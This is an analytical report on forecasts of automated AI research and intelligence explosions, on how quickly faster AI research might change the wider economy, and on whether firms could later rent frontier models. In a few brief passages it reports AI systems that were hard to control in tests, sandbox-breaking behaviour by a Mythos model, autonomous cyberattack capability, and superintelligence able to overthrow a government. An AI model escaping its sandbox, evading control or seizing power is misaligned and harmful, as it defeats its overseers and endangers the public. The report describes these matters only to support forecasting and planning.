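The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members now forecast several milestones separately. The earliest is full automation of coding, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher". A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

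In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark of Anthropic forecasts AI research without human involvement, by a system that could plausibly build its own successor. This is less demanding than a superhuman researcher, because such a system might still work more slowly or less cleverly than a good human team. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, reports a similar plan from the company's chief scientist, with an AI "research intern" due by late 2026. These dates are targets with no stated probability, and a company may set such targets to focus its staff or impress investors.

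Others forecast superintelligence or the automation of all work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel gives dates for the automation of AI research and for AI as good as the best experts in every field. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave much later dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, is worried about superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The broadest figures come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, before most of the progress behind the other current forecasts.

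| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machine at or above the level of the baby Newton | 1978 | 1962 |
| Vinge | Singularity through greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | 2005 |
| Grace's survey | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 | 2023 |
| Grace's survey | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 | 2023 |
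| OpenAI (target) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 2025 |
| Clark | AI research without humans | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Full automation of coding | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | August 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
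| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years | November 2026 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 |
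| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | November 2026 |

Several of these forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate is for a world that carries on as it is. Both are calling for a pause or slowdown. If they get one, their dates will turn out too early, even if they are right about the technology.

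### Extending a trend

The simplest way to estimate a date is to extrapolate a trend. Most forecasters have used the trend in METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Clark puts the best model's time horizon at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026.

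A forecast based on a trend can be wrong because the trend's slope changes. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a lecture from a research centre at MIT, assumed that the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months, and predicted that AI would manage a full day's work in early 2027. By Clark's figures, AI did so about a year earlier.

Forecasters also have to decide what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Nobody knows, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* allows that no finite horizon may be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% reliability, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. With his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

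By August the group preferred to extend a different trend, the speed-up that programmers get from AI. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so in the model the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

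The answer depends heavily on how much AI is already helping, which is uncertain. Anthropic's staff survey suggested a fourfold speed-up in April, whereas a METR study found at most a 1.2-fold speed-up, which METR thought was probably too low. With the other two estimates unchanged, a fourfold speed-up gives a date of September 2027, and a 1.2-fold speed-up gives the spring of 2029, some twenty months later.

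### Modelling the research loop

A trend line leaves out the feedback that an intelligence explosion would need, so the AI Futures Project also models the research loop inside an AI company. The user sets how strongly each part of the loop affects the next, and the model calculates a range of dates.

This method's weakness is that feedback magnifies errors in its assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because its makers expected AI to speed up research less in the early stages. The method also misses the effects of anything its assumptions leave out. Until August 2026, the model did not include the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms. Adding this step made very fast explosions less likely, as one would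 expect if each generation takes a minimum time.

Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. In response, they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

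Discarding the runs that don't match what has happened is sensible, but it makes the result depend on one uncertain measurement. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3-fold, in which case the filter has kept the wrong runs. The model had also just failed, and its makers have only preliminary ideas about why. They say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

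Agreement between methods can also create false confidence. In August, forecasts based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue all gave Kokotajlo about the same date for automated coding, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same person had guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

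### Asking people

Surveys draw on far more people, but small changes to the question can shift the answer by decades. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately about machines that could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two answers should be close, but they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Neither date alone represents the view of AI researchers.

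For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to help programmers first, then handle parts of a research project, and finally run whole projects, but they disagreed about how long this would take. Sixteen expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

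The main division was between researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, and academics, who more often thought that a conceptual breakthrough was still missing. One company researcher was already planning around a time horizon that doubled every four months. At that rate, five more doublings from the date of the interviews would reach 40-hour tasks in the spring of 2027. A doctoral student replied, in effect, that such trends do not measure original ideas, because even experts often cannot tell beforehand which idea will change a field.

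Each side had an explanation for the other's view. People in the companies said they had watched one confident objection after another turn out false. Academics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reasons to exaggerate. But academics face pressures too, and one participant said that anybody who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

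Field and colleagues do not claim to have measured a consensus. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 accepted, ten of whom they had found through personal contacts and recommendations. They chose people who worked on related subjects, so the sample probably contains a higher proportion of believers than the field does. The interviews took place more than a year before METR's assessment, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

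Experts who rely on the same evidence can also make the same error. The people who proposed early dates this November know one another well and were largely reacting to the same report. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra, whose extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year, is married to Christiano. This does not make either of them wrong, but five forecasts based on METR's unpublished evidence count for much less than five independent ones.

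### Why Patel moved and Erdil did not

Patel had been a prominent doubter before he changed his mind. In 2025, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a person in all areas) at 60% by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. His main reason for doubt was that models don't learn on the job as people do. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that this makes them less productive, and he rejects the idea that a model like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

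Patel changed his view of AI research because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. They are much better at proving things than at asking deep questions or founding new fields, but Patel argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so a thousand proofs of obscure conjectures may be worth little to them, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works and doesn't much care why it works. Persistent search through combinations of known ideas would therefore be extremely valuable to the company.

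His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A researcher friend of Patel's argues that it could have been invented two years earlier, since others had already found the main ingredients. An AI that tirelessly combined ideas from neighbouring fields might have invented it then.

Clark makes a similar case with less mathematics. He argues that most progress in AI comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes a lot of engineering but few original insights. He cites a test in which AI agents fine-tuned small models about half as effectively as the professionals at AI companies. He also acknowledges, as evidence against his case, that a decade after AlphaGo's Move 37 astonished professional Go players, he can point to no newer move or discovery that has replaced it as the standard example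 of AI insight.

The transformer example relies on hindsight. The path looks short now that people know which ingredients to combine, but a search in 2015 would also have turned up many combinations that led nowhere. Testing a training method also costs far more than checking a proof, so poor judgement, the main weakness of the agents that failed at open-ended research this year, would be expensive. Patel is probably right that AI research needs less originality than great mathematics, but his dates also depend on the judgement it still needs being easy to acquire, or cheap to replace with more experiments.

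Erdil disagrees about a later step. He accepts that better AI will use a fixed stock of chips and data more efficiently, but for an explosion this feedback must continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades, so that something like ten years of progress happens in six months. He thinks there is too little evidence to give that a high probability, and put it at 10–20% over the next three years; Patel's summary of the discussion gives about 20% before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. He considers full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly afterwards.

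Both figures are defensible, because estimates of the return to research fall on either side of the threshold and nobody has established how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, but their expectations for next year are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

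### How earlier forecasts fared

Good's machine did not appear in 1978, but not all later forecasts have proved too early. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 is still four years away. Kurzweil's date of 2045 seemed extravagant to many readers in 2005, but it is later than most of the current forecasts in the table.

Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with time horizons of eight hours by that summer. In August, Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this had not happened, although the horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Yet by Clark's figures, models passed eight hours only about half a year later.

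Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 for several years, 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out, and the end of 2029 by August 2025. He now expects superintelligence in 2027 again. The scenario's date matched his median when the project began but was a year earlier than his median by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept 2027 mainly because he still considered it the most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median when many of the remaining possibilities lie far in the future.

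In August 2026 the group found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The section on coding automation in early 2026 was nearly accurate. The section on China was less so, since Beijing does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects. Three months later, the group concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The actual situation can hardly have changed that much in one autumn, so much of the swing must come from poor measurement.

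A forecaster can also predict a milestone correctly but misjudge what it would mean. In 2023, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson thought it would be just another benchmark. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Patel admits in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson was right.

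### Planning over five years

A firm planning to the end of 2031 cannot get a date from these forecasts. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that full automation of coding would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. This 80% range begins within the first year of the plan and ends almost 39 years after the plan does.

The forecasts are more useful as probabilities. A firm that gave Erdil and Kokotajlo equal weight would put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about one in three or a little higher, though that is only an average of two opinions. Erdil's 20% is already too high to leave out of a five-year plan, while Kokotajlo's higher figure still leaves a large chance that no explosion happens by then. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion in *Quickly, There's No Time*, although his own dates are early. He argues that a plan is bad if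 it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

So a firm should be wary of borrowing heavily on the assumption that AI will do most of its work by 2028, and equally wary of signing a ten-year contract that makes sense only if AI doesn't. It should also revisit these forecasts more than once a year. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 this autumn, so a plan based on his August forecast would have been out of date before the next annual review.

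The event that matters to most firms is the arrival of AI that can do most of their own mental work, which also differs slightly from the events in the table. A superhuman AI researcher might exist inside one company for some time before other firms can use it. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to reserve models that can speed up AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. A firm can learn more about its own position by giving each new model the same set of the firm's real tasks, including tedious and badly specified ones, and recording how many the model completes without help.

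## Whether faster AI research would quickly change the wider economy

An AI company could double its pace of research several times before a law firm or a furniture maker noticed any change. Faster research affects such firms only if AI gets better at the work their customers pay for, and if competitors, suppliers or customers start using it.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, since AI can speed up AI research without being able to sell insurance or run a warehouse.

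The wider economy's gains from faster AI research depend on how much each algorithmic improvement also makes AI better at other work. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three. If these doublings raise AI's broad capability by 8%, 4% and 2%, broad capability improves at about 8% a year throughout, even though algorithmic progress keeps accelerating. If every doubling raised it by 8%, broad capability would accelerate too. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit to other work could shrink, because more computing might make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms while a lack of data held it back elsewhere.

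They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would occur mainly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics, and perhaps in the parts of chemistry that lead to new materials. Software companies could therefore be in trouble long before hotels are.

### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

The economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2026 that faster AI research would not quickly change the wider economy. People who are best at mathematics do tend to learn other hard jobs well, and it seems natural to expect the same of AI. But Hanson gave the example of a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold mathematical advice to the world. It would not get rich, because the world buys little mathematical advice and skill in mathematics helps too little in other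 trades.

The disagreement over how quickly AI would change the economy stems partly from an older one about intelligence. If intelligence consists of a few general methods for learning, AI that has mastered them in one field can quickly master other fields. If it is a large library of separate skills, developers have to put a lot of work into each. Hanson favors the second view, and thinks that cleverer people mostly have the same skills but brains that run them better. He expects that even explosive progress in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through most of the world economy. His one exception is a single AI far ahead of the others at military and security software, which could upset the balance of power.

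His economic evidence is mixed. He says that AI has made little headway in most other jobs, which fits the poor results Epoch AI got when it tried six models on its own office work. He also says that AI companies' revenue has levelled off, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly threefold growth a year. Finally, he points out that programmers' total wages have not noticeably risen, as economists would predict if AI made programmers much more productive. A reader replied that coding agents had been obviously useful for only about a year, and that managers had not yet completed an annual round of pay reviews and hiring plans with them. The prediction also assumes that customers want much more software when it gets cheaper.

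The best reply to Hanson is that AI could acquire skills in bulk even though they are separate. Dwarkesh Patel, in the passage Noahpinion quotes, points out that AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it could practise thousands of times and check its answers. He expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise and are scored. This could work well for bookkeeping, where a program can compare the accounts with a correct set. It is less promising for managing staff or winning over a supplier, where results take months and nobody can replay the situation.

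Cunningham and colleagues mention another way that faster AI research could change the wider economy. AI working on narrow benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its own weights while in use. Such a system could learn a job by doing it, as a new employee does, so Hanson's library would matter much less. Today's models cannot do this, so Hanson's doubt is reasonable for now, but AI laboratories are trying hard to remove the weakness it depends on.

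### The slowest step

Even AI with broad capabilities would meet delays inside firms. Suppose a consultancy needs ten hours of work for each report, eight for writing it and two for checking it and agreeing it with the client. If AI makes the writing instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, each report still takes two hours, so output can rise at most fivefold. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, output rises by a factor of

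1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If writing takes eight of every ten hours (p = 0.8), doing it ten times as fast gives 3.6 times the output, and doing it a hundred times as fast gives 4.8 times. A far better writing model would then add almost nothing, because the other two hours limit output to five times the old level. If AI also took over half of those two hours, the limit would double to ten times. Automating the last steps therefore raises output much more than their share of the hours suggests, and a firm may see modest gains for years and then a sudden jump.

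The fivefold figure holds only if the people who used to write reports can do the checking. If eight people write reports and only two specialists can approve them, automating the writing saves the firm money on writers but does not raise output.

Software development is the best place to look for this effect, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

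| What the developer produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the work people still have to do to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for reviewers. In the standard formula with equal weights, unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by 26% if nobody put in more effort there.

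Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four large app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data do not show which explanation is right.

The study has a few weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, although the researchers ran the same test on coding tools without AI to check for misleading results. Releases may also contain more or better features than they used to, which a count of releases misses. The study largely omits software that companies write for their own use, which might benefit a firm even if it sells no apps. The 30% figure probably understates the total benefit, but it is hard to explain without a bottleneck why the effect on finished products is so much smaller than the effect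 on code.

A programmer commenting on Hanson's post illustrated the bottleneck by saying that even if AI rewrote part of the company's software to run three times as fast, colleagues might reject the change because they would first have to understand and trust it. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises firms to find where people spend too much time and use AI there, since automating one stage achieves little if the work then waits at the next.

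### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each year such a system needs a tenth as much computing power and companies have 2.5 times as much to use. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

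"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the ten years, allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. It then raises the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over a decade, that is an increase of roughly ten million times, a thousand times more than required. The argument therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but it requires AI that can do almost all the mental work of research.

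MacAskill and Moorhouse also respond to the objection that the slowest step limits progress. They argue that the overall rate of progress is an average across fields, so a standstill in medicine would not prevent a century's worth of progress if mathematics, computing and biology that relies on simulation moved fast enough. This is a fair way to count discoveries, but it is less convincing for products, most of which need several kinds of progress at once. Even if AI designs a drug in an afternoon, for example, the drug still has to go through trials in people.

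In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They distinguish three steps: inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and changing working habits, organisations and laws so that people can use those products widely. The third step can go only as fast as people and institutions adapt.

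Part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own argument supports this. They compare the accelerated decade they describe to the past century with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They use the comparison to warn about rushed decisions, but managers and regulators with so little time would also be slow to adopt anything new. So laboratories might make a century's worth of discoveries while most firms used only a few years' worth.

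Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on people continuing to do the work of adopting AI. AI might spread much faster than earlier machines did if it could take over a whole job and help redesign the jobs around it, but probably not if a person has to check each result.

### How many firms use AI

The latest official figures for the United States show fairly fast but undramatic growth in firms' use of AI. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of firms with employees whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the survey, 17.3% said yes in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The figure for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0%, but by then an executive order had made the bureau replace "Artificial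 Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, as Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

If AI use keeps growing at the past year's pace of about eight percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using it around the end of 2029. Adoption may well speed up before then, but firms have not shown signs of rushing to adopt it so far. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that, between December and May, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The actual rate from June to early October was 21–25%, only slightly higher than expected.

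Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison's averages of six surveys up to early October show that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50. Since most firms are small, the share of all firms using AI understates the share of people who work at one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

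Other estimates are higher because they measure different things. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. That figure seems to be based on data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical.

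None of these numbers measures how much the work has changed. A firm can truthfully answer yes to the Census Bureau if one employee asked a chatbot to polish an email. Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

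### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined such a singularity as a boundary beyond which growth accelerates sharply because ever faster improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. His central question was how easily information technology can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing can drive growth by itself, but otherwise the conventional inputs hold growth back. If AI did start to transform the whole economy, national statistics should eventually show it.

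Nordhaus proposed six signs to look for:

- capital, such as machines and software, easily replaces labour;
- productivity grows faster and faster;
- capital's share of national income rises, eventually towards 100%;
- the amount of capital rises relative to output;
- information technology makes up more of the capital;
- more productivity growth escapes the official accounts.

The tests suggested that no singularity was near. For example, productivity growth was slowing, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum's summary. The summary took the result to mean that a singularity would not happen before 2100.

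The most recent update is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. On 1 July 2026, two of its twelve signs gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall. Output growth and productivity growth, the most direct signs, were among the neutral ones.

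An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it is in the top fifth of the range the lab would expect had its trend gone flat after 2010. Six of the twelve indicators meet this threshold, while two or three would be expected to by chance. But an indicator can also meet it by continuing an older trend. This applies to both strong signals, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets, which were rising long before today's AI.

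Some of the people who watch these numbers are still worried. In July, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement that the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, helped to organise. Its signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could bring a change larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The lack of upheaval in the statistics does not refute this warning, because the tracker is designed to measure effects that have already happened. A firm that waited for the statistics to move would be responding to changes already under way.

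### Sudden change in one industry at a time

National economic figures can also change little while individual industries change dramatically. Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that a technology usually does little for an industry until it is useful enough to be worth adopting, and that the industry's productivity then rises very quickly, but only briefly. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities" and cites studies that found the pattern with electric power and computer-controlled machines.

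If an economy had twenty equally large industries and AI doubled the output of one each year, firms in that industry would see a dramatic change. But the economy as a whole would grow by 5% in the first year and by slightly less in each later year, which would look like an ordinary boom. Faster AI research could bring these doublings closer together. If ten industries doubled their output in the first year and the other ten in the second, the economy would grow by 50% and then by 33%, and the change would be obvious.

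In the slower case, a firm can learn almost nothing from the national growth rate about when AI will sharply raise output in its own industry. Software is probably the industry nearest to a threshold, but by Demirer and colleagues' figures it had not fully crossed one by early 2026, since a large increase in new code led to only 30% more releases. A firm in another industry can watch for AI starting to check and approve work as well as draft it, because removing those last human steps can multiply a competitor's output within a single budget year.

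## Whether a firm that waited could buy the technology on arrival

A firm that has done nothing about AI may still hope to catch up by paying for it. The case for waiting has three premises:

1. Developers sell AI as a service, so a firm can rent it without building anything.
2. Newer models are better, and the price of any given level of ability falls.
3. When AI can do most of the firm's mental work, developers will sell the firm that AI too, in whatever quantity it needs.

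If all three premises are true, the firm can rent on arrival what its rivals spent years preparing for, and it never pays for tools that soon go out of date. The argument leaves out the need to reorganise work around a bought technology, but a firm has to obtain the technology first. Most firms that use AI already rent it, so the first premise is safe to accept. The third is a prediction about how companies will behave, and they may have good reasons to behave differently.

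### Better models for less money

Recent prices support the second premise. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest Fable model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the version released ten weeks earlier. Over those ten weeks, the score on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. A firm that waited from September to November to buy got a much better model for less money.

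Cheaper models are not far behind the most capable ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot charges a quarter of Fable's price for a model that roughly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Moonshot's own benchmarks.

However, a firm's bill can rise even as the price of a token falls, because a model that works on a task for days uses far more tokens than one that answers a question.

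### Whether the best models will be for sale

Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions told Mills that the strongest models had proved very hard to control in tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

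The sources were anonymous, and neither company has announced such a policy. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, while OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Developers also train many versions they never intend to sell. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 was a smaller improvement than Claude Mythos. Customers probably missed little, since Anthropic released an improved Fable less than three weeks later.

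So far, developers have more often sold a restricted version of a model than withheld it entirely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can pay to use Fable, but its safeguards redirect many cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI also initially reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

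An insurer loses very little under this arrangement, but a drug company or a security firm could lose a great deal if Anthropic turned down its application. Some harmless requests also trigger the safeguards, although Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor.

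The restrictions on the first Mythos model did not last long. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Less than three months later, the company put a safer model of the same class on general sale (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that also builds such attacks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

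Early access still had some value while it lasted. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* quotes a summary of a paper about 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They disclosed about 120% more software flaws than a group of Chinese technology firms that could not get the model, and about 40% more than 26 large firms from other countries. The 40% figure is probably the better estimate of the benefit, because those 26 firms are more like the American ones. But Anthropic chose the 13, and they might have disclosed more flaws even without early access.

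Governments can also take a model off the market. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That month the White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Such an interruption hurts firms that already depend on the model more than firms that have not started, which gives latecomers some reason to wait. But it also means a latecomer cannot count on renting a particular model on a particular day.

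### Whether there would be enough for everyone

Even a model on general sale may be in short supply. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After that, they had to buy credits. Anthropic announced no such cap for firms that pay by the token.

Developers also sell speed separately. Anthropic charges double for a mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as fast, and Moonshot sells a similar option for Kimi. So two firms renting the same model can get very different amounts of work from it in a day.

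These are mild forms of rationing, and a latecomer with money can pay to avoid them. Demand could jump much further when the technology arrives. Suppose developers can run the equivalent of 10 million workers, and firms suddenly want 50 million. Firms with contracts for guaranteed capacity would keep it, and the others would bid for what was left. The highest bids would come from firms that earn the most from each hour of AI work, and a firm still learning to use AI would seldom be one of them.

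Such a shortage might not last long. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate 25-fold yearly growth in running AI systems. At that rate, supply would catch up with a fivefold shortage in six months if demand stayed the same. Demand would probably grow as prices fell, so some firms might have to wait longer.

Firms can also pay other companies to run open-weight models for them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March.

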